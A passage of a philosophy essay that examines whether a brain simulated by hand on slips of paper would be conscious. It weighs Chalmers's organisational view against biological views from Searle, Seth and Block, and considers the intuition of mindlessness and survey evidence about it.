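The weak point in this reply is its treatment of silent neurons. A neuron that doesn't fire affects its neighbours only by not sending them a signal, and an experience may well depend on which neurons are silent. A trough at the expected level also makes a difference only by not moving a float. If silent neurons count as part of the traffic, it isn't obvious why Olympia's troughs don't. The problem is less serious for many-slip execution, because the operator has to read a 0 just as he reads a 1.

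### A happy cup of tea

Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, argues that once we agree that unused rules don't matter, Putnam's argument about the rock applies again. Suppose a robot's program tells it to go from state A to state B if the input is above 0, and to state C otherwise. If we know the input will be 1, we can replace this with an instruction to go from A to B. If we know all the inputs in advance and write out the loops, the robot's whole run becomes a single sequence of states. We can then use Putnam's method to match the successive conditions of a cup of tea to that sequence. If the robot is happy purely because it goes through those states, then the tea is happy too, and every physical object contains conscious minds. Bishop finds this unbelievable and concludes that running a program is never enough for experience.

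Chalmers would answer that the tea couldn't have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop replies with a version of Chalmers's own fading argument. He imagines a row of robots looking at a red square, starting with one that runs the full program. In each later robot, one more branching rule is replaced by a fixed instruction that does what the rule would have done with the actual input. If the last robot experiences nothing, then along the row the experience of red must either fade through tepid pink or vanish suddenly. But Bishop says each replacement only removes a part of the program that this input could never have reached.

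Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist, objected that a machine must be disposed to get other strings of a language right, not just the one it is given, to count as recognising them. Bishop agrees about recognition, which is an ability, but sees no reason why having an experience should depend on how the machine would have responded to a different input. This is a fair answer, and it makes Bishop's case against the requirement about unused inputs at least as strong as Maudlin's.

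But Bishop's replacements remove more than unused pieces. The original robot checks its input during the run before going from A to B, and the simplified one doesn't. Similarly, an operator who tears out unused rules still reads the neighbouring slips, whereas a clerk with a script doesn't. Bishop's argument would be more convincing if he removed only the branches and kept the checks, but the robot at the end of the row would then be much less like a cup of tea.

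Putnam's labels also apply to the condition of the whole cup during each minute. No region of the tea stands for a particular neuron and affects the regions that stand for its neighbours. So if experience requires separate parts that affect one another, one can agree with Bishop that unused rules make no difference and still deny that the tea is conscious.

Someone who thinks a single card can bring about a mind can't give this answer. If we tear out every row the operator doesn't read, the table for the three slips shrinks to Ash, Birch, Cedar and back to Ash, and any clock with three positions goes through a sequence like that. If we instead tear the unused rules out of the brain's many-slip rule book, the operator still has 86 billion marks in front of him and has to read some of them to know what to write on the others.

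## Does consciousness need more than the right organisation?

If the right organisation is enough for experience, levers could replace the operator without affecting the encoded mind. Chalmers uses fading and dancing qualia to argue that it is enough. His critics think that experience also depends on a brain's chemistry, or on its being alive. On their view, slips and levers would have no mind, however good the table. The operator complicates this view because he adds a living, conscious brain to the system.

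### Water pipes

Some of Searle's opponents proposed replacing the program about restaurants with one that reproduces the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle found this an odd suggestion from people in AI, who had promised to explain the mind without studying the brain. He replied by imagining a man who turns valves in a network of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another, and the answer comes out at the far end once the man has turned all the right valves.

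The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks the pipes don't either. If someone suggests that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could memorise the pipes and do all the firings in his imagination. This repeats the case of the memorised program, with the same gap between what the man understands and what the system does. Searle also says the simulation fails because it copies "the wrong things about the brain", reproducing the pattern of firings without the brain's power to produce mental states.

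Searle thinks he understands English because he is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which can cause understanding. He allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains are made of different stuff, just as something chemically different from chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis, and he leaves both questions to experiment. He denies only that running a program could be enough by itself. He says a program's formal properties have no causal power except to produce the next state when something runs the program. The same program can always run on something that lacks the brain's other powers, such as a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum described, made from toilet paper and small stones.

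Chalmers can agree that a program on a shelf causes nothing. But when water runs through the pipes, the flow in one place changes the flow in another, and these causal links can form the same pattern as those in the brain. The pipes still lack the brain's chemistry, so Searle has to explain what that chemistry contributes to experience that the pattern doesn't.

When Chalmers and Searle exchanged letters in 1997, Searle compared a possible artificial brain to an artificial heart. He wrote that scientists would first have to explain consciousness in terms of synapses, peptides and ion channels, but might later find more general principles that "abstract away from the biology". This concedes a lot, because those principles could turn out to be about organisation. Searle thought they couldn't, because he held that functional organisation exists only for an observer, just as tree rings are information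 about a tree's age only to somebody who can read them. This is the same argument he made about the wall and WordStar, and Chalmers's requirement of separate parts answers it in both cases.

In his review of Chalmers, Searle also compared consciousness to the solidity of the pistons in a car engine. Solidity depends on the small parts of the metal, but it is a real cause, since an engine with butter pistons won't run. Searle thinks pain is likewise one of the causes that lead from a hammer blow on the thumb to a cry of "Ouch!" The comparison helps Chalmers more than Searle. A piston can be steel or ceramic, but anything that does a piston's whole job has to be solid. If pain were like this, anything that did the brain's whole job would have to feel pain. Searle could answer that an electric car moves without pistons, but an electric motor works differently from a piston engine, whereas the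 slips copy the brain's causal links one by one.

### Simulated rain and simulated sums

Searle accuses people who expect a program to produce a mind of confusing simulation with duplication. Nobody thinks that a computer simulation of a fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that simulating lactation will produce milk. He regards consciousness as no less biological than digestion. An operator could work by hand through a table that describes a stomach digesting an egg. After months, his slips would describe a digested egg, but no real egg would have been digested.

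In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers answers with a rule:

a simulation of X is an X if and only if being an X depends on organisation alone

To apply it, one replaces a thing's parts, keeps the pattern of cause and effect, and checks whether the result is still an X. A stomach stops digesting if slips of paper replace its acid and enzymes, but the Odd/Even machine still detects parity if a card replaces its wheel. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* similarly points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply.

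The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent recent defender of a biological view of consciousness, says in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation isn't sufficient for rainstorms or digestion, which by definition involve water and food. Some people reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth answers that this assumes a simulated person can feel something, which is the point in dispute.

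The dispute is over whether consciousness depends on organisation alone, as adding does. More examples won't settle it. Consciousness leaves no substance behind, unlike digestion and lactation, but that doesn't show that it resembles adding. A magnet leaves no substance behind either, and slips of paper that describe a magnet won't pick up a pin.

Despite his doubts about consciousness, Seth accepts that an accurate enough simulation of some kinds of intelligence would be intelligent, because he defines intelligence by what a system can do. He says computers do play chess, or at least a version of it. By the same reasoning, Turing's paper machine really played chess against Glennie, and a hand-run system could hold an intelligent conversation without feeling anything.

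### The brain already in the room

Searle holds that a substitute for the brain needs at least the brain's power to cause consciousness, which seems to rule out slips of paper. In his review he applies this principle to thermostats, which he thinks have far too little of that power. But he counts a person working the furnace as a thermostat, so he makes an exception for "the system containing a human brain".

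A thermostat with a person inside it contains everything a brain needs to cause consciousness, but Searle presumably doesn't mean that the thermostat feels cold in addition to whatever the person feels. A system in which a person executes a state table by hand also contains a working human brain, so it passes Searle's test too. His principle sets out what a conscious system must have, but it doesn't explain why a brain that is present should produce one person's experience and not another's.

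Searle's 1980 paper comes closer to an explanation. He says that stones, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have thoughts about anything, whereas an English speaker is the right kind. But he adds that the English speaker gains no additional thoughts by memorising the program, because that won't teach him Chinese. Here Searle returns from biology to the operator's ignorance of Chinese, which doesn't show whether executing the program creates a second mind.

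A biological theorist who wants to exclude the encoded mind therefore needs a condition on how the system *uses* living matter. Several are possible, and they give different results:

| Condition | Levers and slips | Operator and slips | Memorised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system contains a living, conscious brain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Living tissue carries every effect of one record on another | No | Yes | Yes |
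| Living tissue stores the encoded states | No | No | Yes |
| Neurons play the parts of the encoded neurons directly, as in an ordinary brain | No | No | No |

If a mind needed both the right organisation and living tissue to carry the effects, a human operator could bring about a mind that levers couldn't, even though his opinions and moods still wouldn't matter. If the tissue also had to store the states, there would be no mind until he memorised the slips. That would be an odd result for Searle's side, because he invented the memorised version to show that the system understands nothing.

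The condition in the last row avoids both results, and there is some reason to accept it. When the operator changes a slip from 0 to 1, his brain does much the same thing whether the slip belongs to the encoded mind's toothache or to its smell of coffee, because the difference between them is on the paper. What happens in his neurons varies with what he sees, does and feels, so it is suited to determining his own experience but not anyone else's. This reason is weaker for the memorised program, where the toothache and the coffee would differ in his memory and so presumably in his brain tissue. To exclude that version too, a biological theorist must explain why neurons have to do an encoded neuron's work directly rather than by remembering marks.

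### Staying alive

Seth's explanation starts from the fact that brains are alive. Searle used "biological naturalism" to mean that lower-level neurobiological processes produce consciousness, which is a higher-level feature of the brain. Seth uses the name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon or a special life force.

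A computer is built to keep its software separate from its hardware, so that a program gives the same result on another machine. Seth argues that brains have no such division. He cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their firing would both send a signal and help maintain the cell. Another of his examples is nitric oxide, which helps neurons communicate but spreads freely through cell membranes instead of staying at a synapse. Exact timing may matter too. A Turing machine's steps only have to happen in the right order, so the operator can pause for a week between two of them, but it is far from clear that a brain could work with such a delay.

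Seth connects this to experience through predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its guesses. Some of these guesses concern the body, and their main purpose is to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks that emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, reflect this regulation. The need to stay alive extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts, unlike a car factory, which only makes cars.

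We have to infer Seth's verdict on a hand-run system, but he would almost certainly say that the encoded mind doesn't exist. On his view, the same activity must carry the signals and keep alive the system that carries them. The table might describe a hungry woman whose blood sugar is falling, but the slips that record her state don't need sugar. When the operator writes a 1 for a neuron that fires to protect itself, the mark doesn't protect anything. His living brain doesn't meet the requirement for her, because the body it regulates is his own.

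Suppose, though, that the people outside feed the operator only when the encoded woman asks for food. If she stops asking, he starves and nobody updates her slips, so her decisions now help keep alive the body she depends on. It is hard to believe that this change in how he is fed would give her real hunger. Seth could say that it connects her to a living body at only one point, whereas in an animal the connection extends into every cell. That seems right about animals, but it doesn't explain why the cells' involvement should make the difference between feeling hungry and not.

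Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, less plausible but don't disprove it. Some commentaries question the link he makes between life and experience. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks relying on an ambitious form of predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn". Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. If Kleiner is right, a machine could have them too. A pile of slips would still lack them unless it regulated and repaired itself, so his objection strengthens the case for conscious robots more than the case for the encoded mind.

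### Meat machines

Ned Block, who published *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* in 2026, thinks that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that the biological machinery beneath the brain's computations is necessary. His view doesn't depend on self-maintenance. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he distinguishes a computational process, which is whatever fills a certain causal role, from the "subcomputational" machinery that fills it. In a brain, the role might be to pass on a signal when enough neighbours have fired, and the machinery would include the chemicals that cross the gap between cells. A critic can say that this machinery carries out smaller computations. Block replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational.

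Block's evidence is that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. He made this point in a 2022 post, after a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model was sentient, and added that we would be foolish to think it unimportant. Michael Pelczar quotes the remark in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. The warning is reasonable, but those systems also share many other features, including the kind of organisation that Chalmers thinks sufficient, and we can't tell which of them matter by looking only at brains.

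The operator makes Block's proposal harder to state, because electrical and chemical signals do carry information from one slip to the next. Every mark the operator reads goes through his synapses before he writes another. Block would have to add that the electrochemical machinery must fill the encoded mind's own computational roles, not just the role of a clerk. With that addition, his view rules out consciousness in the slips. This conclusion about his 2026 view is an inference, though it fits the doubt he had already expressed in print about whether there is anything it is like to be the Chinese system.

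Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness besides its functions, whereas Rosa Cao, as Pelczar explains, thinks biology is necessary because nothing else can perform all those functions. If the operator's table leaves out one of them, he could try to add it, for example with extra slips that record the amount of nitric oxide at each point in the brain. Seth, who draws on Cao's work, says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places. But updating 86 billion slips by hand is also infeasible, and the thought experiment already assumes that the operator can do it.

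Seth anticipates this sort of answer. He doubts that we can learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws probably forbid. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to build a silicon brain, but it doesn't help resolve the disagreement between Block and Chalmers, which is about whether a complete copy of the organisation would be conscious if one existed.

### Biology as a kind of organisation

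Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it isn't always clear which property animals are supposed to have that computers lack, or why it matters. When biological theorists name a property, they often describe something a body *does*. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that even Searle's view can count as functionalism, though organic rather than computational, because he allows that other materials might have the brain's causal powers.

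The paper also discusses Milinkovic and Aru's proposal that consciousness may require a biological *style* of computation, which other materials could in principle share. Such computation is "hybrid", mixing continuous change with discrete steps. Its energy supply affects what it computes, and its large-scale and small-scale workings are inseparable. The slips work very differently, since a 1 in thick ink does the same as a 1 in thin ink and the operator's energy supply isn't part of the calculation. One can infer that the proposal counts against the encoded mind, whether an operator or levers move the slips. But the reason for linking these features to experience is again hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) says of an account of this kind that the connection "remains somewhat implicit".

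*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) says that biological naturalism need not be incompatible with computational functionalism, and recommends using it as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter. This approach leaves open whether the operator could bring about a mind. If research pointed to processing that a table can capture, he could carry it out, but if it pointed to something like heat or chemistry, he couldn't. An intermediate position is also possible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that one can reject computational functionalism and still think that a digital machine would be conscious if its hardware had the right architecture. On that view, a chip might have a mind that the operator's paperwork lacks, even though neither is alive.

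Pelczar requires less than Chalmers does, and thinks that even the inner organisation is unnecessary. He imagines a person whose brain is gone and whose body is controlled by a computer, by radio, using an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the present state of her senses in the first, sends her muscles the instruction beside it in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Her body responds to every situation, actual or possible, exactly as it did before. Most functionalists would say that the spreadsheets have no mind. Pelczar argues that anything whose output surface depends on earlier states of its input surface in the same way as a brain's does has the same thoughts as that brain and, by a law of nature, the same experience. He supports the claim about experience with his own version of the dancing qualia argument.

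If Pelczar is right, an operator with printed sheets could presumably do as well as the computer, as long as he kept up with the woman's body or it slowed down to his pace. He could use one card or 86 billion slips, and he might not even need a table. Suppose he knew the woman so well that he could work out, from any state of her senses, exactly how she would move and what she would say. By Pelczar's standard, a second mind would exist even then, although every answer came from the operator's own thoughts about her.

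## How far can we trust the sense that such a system has no mind?

Many people deny that there is a second mind in Pelczar's spreadsheets or a clerk's slips before they hear any argument. They picture a clerk at a desk with pencil and paper, and it seems obvious to them that nobody else there could have a toothache. This impression deserves weight if it responds to whatever makes a thing conscious, but much less if it comes from how people picture the scene, since they usually leave out nearly all of the work the clerk would have to do.

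### How long the work takes

Suppose that each operation takes the operator ten seconds, which is generous for anybody multiplying long numbers by hand. A small language model, a program that writes text one word-piece at a time, might have 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. To produce a word-piece it uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 3 billion operations, so the operator would need

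3 × 10⁹ × 10 seconds ≈ 950 years

for a piece of text that may be shorter than the word "toothache".

The figure for a brain is much less certain. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dennett adds that this could be too low by several powers of ten if molecules inside each neuron do some of the processing. Taking the estimate as it stands, the work grows as follows:

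| What the operator works through | Operations | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the Odd/Even machine | 1 | 10 seconds |
| One word-piece from the small language model | 3 × 10⁹ | 950 years |
| A thousandth of a second of a brain | 10¹² | 320,000 years |
| One second of a brain | 10¹⁵ | 320 million years |
| One minute of a brain | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 19 billion years |

The last figure is longer than the age of the universe. The 86 billion on/off slips give a rough check on it. At a thousand rounds for each second of the encoded life, the operator would have to make 86 trillion slip updates per encoded second, which would take 27 million years at ten seconds each. If he needed ten seconds for each of a slip's thousand neighbours, it would take 27 billion years. Sejnowski's estimate falls between the two. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly and never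 rested, they could complete one second of the encoded life in about two weeks.

A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. An operator who worked for eighty years without a break would get through only a quarter of a millionth of a second of the brain's activity, far less than one impulse. Looking into the room and finding no hint of a toothache is therefore like observing a living brain for a quarter of a microsecond, which is too short a time to expect to find one. The familiar picture of a clerk at a desk is thus poor evidence that the slips have no experiences, although the operator's slowness doesn't make it any likelier that they do.

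### Is a slow mind still a mind?

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block considers the objection that a mind run by the population of China would be too slow to register ordinary events before they ended, or to talk or play bridge with us. He replies with the case of beings whose conversations show up only on time-lapse film. He adds that these beings could make sense of us only by watching films of us greatly slowed down.

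Block thinks that treating our own time scale as all-important is "crudely behavioristic", because it makes having a mind depend on whether others can interact with it at their usual pace. He adds that even if slowness did matter, a system of little men working at normal speed is at least possible, and he doubts that it would feel anything. So slowness can't fully explain his own impression that such a system has no mind, though it may explain other people's.

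Dennett gives speed a larger role, calling it "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act can't look after itself. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we may therefore call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. An operator running a brain by hand would be ten billion times slower than the beer-can machine.

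But Dennett thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings. If everything that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He doubts whether it makes sense to slow down the whole outside world, but it does for the hand-run system, because the encoded mind's surroundings reach it only as slips of paper. If the people outside deliver one second's worth of sights and sounds every 320 million years, the encoded woman has as much time to duck a ball as anyone else.

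Dennett's argument in *Fast Thinking* is about the control of behaviour, and he leaves consciousness for another occasion. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a mind too slow to duck a ball feels it hit. To argue that slowness destroys experience, we would need a theory like Seth's, on which exact timing may be part of how a living brain works.

### While the operator sleeps

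If the operator works sixteen hours a day, the slips sit untouched for the other eight. This slows the process but changes nothing else, as long as the incoming slips wait for him. The encoded mind, if it exists, can't notice the gap, because noticing it would require something different to be written on at least one slip.

Would the system have any experience while its operator slept? Suppose the encoded mind has a toothache that lasts a tenth of a second in its own time. If each operation takes ten seconds, the operator would sleep through about 17 billion nights before the toothache ended. If the pain stopped whenever he slept, it would stop and restart about 17 billion times, though the encoded mind would feel a single brief twinge.

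The pauses at night differ only in length from those that occur all day, since no mark changes while the operator reads a rule or reaches for a pencil. Anyone who says that an eight-hour pause interrupts the experience should say whether a ten-second pause does too, and if not, how long a pause has to be. There may be no good answer, because the question assumes that a toothache must be either present or absent at every instant of the operator's time. A game of chess by post, for example, can go on for a month even if nothing chess-like happens while both players are asleep.

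Unlike a game of chess, which is still in progress while nobody moves, a pain may have to be going on at every moment of its existence. A pile of paper in a dark room isn't doing anything, and on this view the operator's sleep is only the most obvious sign of the problem. But the objection applies equally to a lever-operated machine that is switched off at night, and to any computer whose parts stay still between steps. It also requires an account of how short a moment can be, since a nerve impulse takes time and a quarter of a microsecond of brain activity probably isn't enough for a pain.

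### The luminous room

Something can also happen too slowly for us to detect. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) invented an argument about light to match Searle's argument about minds. They set it just after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| Searle's argument | The argument against Maxwell |
|---|---|
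| Programs are purely formal. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Minds have meaningful contents. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Form alone is not enough for meaning. | Forces alone are not enough for luminance. |
| So programs are not enough for minds. | So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. |

To support the third line, Maxwell's opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch black.

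The man in the Churchlands' dark room moves his magnet too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he moves it up and down once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, and far too weak for the eye to register. Maxwell could insist that the room is full of very feeble light, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. The Churchlands conclude that the dark room is no evidence about light, and that Searle's room may seem dark to us only because we know so little about what understanding consists of. An operator running a brain by hand is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁶, an even greater shortfall than that of the man with the magnet.

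They nevertheless agree with Searle, and with most people's intuition, that the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they don't treat that intuition as evidence. Instead, they think the kind of program in the room has the wrong architecture for a mind, because the brain works through huge numbers of simple units acting at once.

The luminous room comparison can also count against the encoded mind. Waves 300,000 kilometres long aren't visible, because the effects of light depend partly on its frequency. If consciousness were similar, it might require activity at a certain rate, and slowing a brain down by 10¹⁶ would then end its experience even though its organisation stayed the same. Maxwell's theory predicted how the slow waves would differ from the fast ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of consciousness. We therefore can't use the luminous room to decide whether slowness matters,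 only to show that a room can look dark for reasons unrelated to the principle in dispute.

Searle (1990) replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* that the analogy fails, because electromagnetic waves are physical causes and symbols as such aren't. Someone could appeal instead to the physical powers of whatever runs the program, but this would give up strong AI, according to which the material doesn't matter. Chalmers avoids this choice by relying on the pattern of physical causes among the slips.

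Searle also denied that his argument had anything to do with common sense. He took it to be a logical truth that uninterpreted symbols aren't thoughts, and tried to show that denying this leads to inconsistency. In his example, the bored operator decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock market predictions. "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" Searle asks. But a neurologist could read a patient's nerve impulses as chess moves too, and the patient would go on thinking about lunch. We may not know what makes the patient's thoughts be about lunch, but that doesn't mean we have found a contradiction. Dennett suspected that Searle's case depended on "deep-seated intuitions most people have about consciousness", and the chess example does little to remove that suspicion.

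### Walking around inside a brain

The impression is much older than computers. In a passage of the *Monadology* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive. He enlarges it in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

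The encyclopedia suggests imagining a brain large enough for a visitor to walk between the neurons. He would see squirts of chemicals and nothing to explain why the brain's owner was enjoying a piece of music. He would have the same impression that people have about the clerk and the slips, that no mind is present, and he would be wrong, because the owner is conscious. Cole's conscious neurons, which couldn't believe that their work produced a mind, would be making the same mistake.

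Leibniz could accept this result, since he didn't think matter ever perceives anything. Searle can't, because he thinks brains cause consciousness. The encyclopedia remarks that when Searle replaced the Chinese symbols with water pipes, he could no longer appeal only to the operator's ignorance, and so "we rely on our Leibnizian intuition that water-works don't understand". If he trusts that intuition about pipes, he needs a reason to ignore it about neurons.

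The sense that such a system has no mind seems to depend largely on seeing it from the inside, as a visitor would. Searle agreed that it would be reasonable to credit a convincing enough android with understanding, but only until we learned that it contained a computer shuffling symbols. Stories show us androids from the outside, while the Chinese room thought experiment shows us the system from the inside. We almost always see people from the outside. Surgeons see their patients from both the outside and the inside, and they don't usually stop believing in their patients' minds. Nobody could have both views of an operator with 86 billion slips, because he would take far longer than a human lifetime to produce a sentence.

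Another possible explanation is that people expect a mind to contain an observer. *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, by Masley, attributes much of the resistance to machine minds to a picture in which a unified self watches its own experiences as if they were on a screen, though it offers no data on how common this picture is. Anyone who holds it and looks for an observer in the room will find only the operator, who doesn't understand Chinese. They wouldn't find an observer inside a brain either.

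### Block's defence of the impression

Block accepts that intuitions can be corrected. People once found it obvious that the earth stood still. Linguists accept "The horse raced past the barn fell" as grammatical, although most people hear it as a mistake until they realise that "raced" means "that was raced". He also concedes that no physical mechanism seems a likely seat of experience, "least of all a brain", and asks whether a lump of quivering grey matter is any more plausible than a crowd of little men.

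He nonetheless thinks that two facts justify treating the little men differently from brains. The first is that we know things with brains can have experience, because we have both. This overrides any doubt that the look of a brain might raise, even though we have no theory of how brains produce experience. We have no such knowledge about heads full of little men. The second is that the little men were trained to imitate us, whereas nobody designed us to imitate anything. If their robot screams and winces, the best explanation is that its designers wanted it to scream and wince as we do, so its behaviour gives us no reason to infer that it is in pain.

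Knowing that brains have minds removes the doubt about brains, but it doesn't make the impression of mindlessness any more reliable about other things. Suppose a metal detector has been tested on only one object known to be metal, and it stayed silent. We could ignore its silence about that object, but it would be odd to trust its silence about the next one. By Block's own account, brains are the case where a mechanism that feels seems *least* plausible, and they are also the only case we can check.

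It is also unclear who "we" are, since each person knows directly about only one conscious brain, their own. Searle treats the control of behaviour as no evidence either way, so Dennett asks how he could rule out that left-handed people's brains only imitate the powers of real minds. Block would presumably answer that left-handed and right-handed brains are alike in every way that could matter. That is surely right, but he would then be extending his own case to others by relying on a view about which similarities count. The slips of paper share a brain's organisation but not its neurophysiology, and the impression that paper can't feel gives us no reason to favour either similarity unless we already trust that impression.

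The point about imitation is stronger. If somebody wrote the table to produce screams, that explains the screams, so they don't show that anything is in pain, just as the excellent Chinese replies didn't show that anybody understood them. But this doesn't show that imitations lack what they imitate. An artificial heart imitates a heart, and it does pump blood. The crews of Block's tiny spaceships deliberately imitate matter, and he thinks that a person made of this imitation matter could still feel pain. Whether a copy shares a property depends on what the property requires and how much was copied, and a table that describes every neuron copies much more than screams.

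Block's final position is more cautious than the impression that the system has no mind. He says we should reject a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that nothing else supports, if we can't explain the absurdity away, and if we have no good reason to believe the doctrine. He adds that new explanations could defeat his argument. Chalmers's case of the fading experiences, published almost twenty years later, is meant to give independent support for the consequence Block found absurd. The pace of the work, the view from inside and the search for an inner observer could together explain why it seems absurd. None of this is proof, but it should make us less confident in the impression. Any remaining doubt that the system has a mind then depends on what the biological theories can justify by argument.

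### What surveys can tell us

Philosophers mostly side with Searle about the room. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives figures from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, who could accept or lean towards more than one answer:

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Understands 18%; doesn't understand 67%; other 15% | 1,031 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%; dualism 22%; identity theory 13%; panpsychism 8%; eliminativism 5%; other 29% | 1,020 |
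| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Accept 39%; reject 27% | 1,092 |

A further 122 people skipped the question about the room or said they didn't know enough about it. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. They put the question about the room to a random sixth of these, and the rest saw it only if they chose to answer extra questions. With about a thousand answers, chance would move the 67 per cent by only about three points either way. A greater worry is that people with a strong interest in such questions may have been more likely to answer.

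The survey question reads "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" It doesn't specify whether it means the operator or the whole system, so a supporter of the systems reply could truthfully say that the operator doesn't understand. Churchland and Churchland would belong with the 67 per cent who answered "doesn't understand", although they think Searle's argument fails. The question is also about understanding, not experience, and Searle's room needn't run a table that copies a brain. Nearly twice as many respondents favoured functionalism about consciousness as thought that the room understands, so at least some functionalists must either deny that this room has the right organisation or separate understanding from consciousness.

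Psychological experiments have studied this impression more directly. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People found it natural to say that a company wanted or intended something, but much less natural to say that it was feeling something. Knobe and Prinz took this to show that ordinary people have a notion of experience and don't apply it on the basis of function alone. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery objected that companies also behave differently from people, so the reluctance may have nothing to do with what companies are made of. Bryce Huebner and colleagues compared participants in the United States and Hong Kong, and found that the reluctance to attribute experience to groups depended partly on culture.

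A company isn't organised like anybody's brain, so these results bear on the hand-run system only indirectly. Someone who finds the sentence "the company feels depressed" odd may be right about companies and have no settled view about 86 billion slips. The cultural difference is more relevant. If people in one city find the idea that groups have experiences less absurd than people in another do, while the facts about groups are the same in both, at least some of the impression comes from something other than those facts.

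Surveys can correct the claim that everybody finds a certain case obvious, and experiments can show that a judgement shifts with wording or upbringing when it shouldn't. But neither can show whether the judgement is right, however many people share it. When most doctors agree about a drug, they have usually seen trials that could have proved them wrong. Philosophers who disagree about whether the room understands have never been able to check a single such case.
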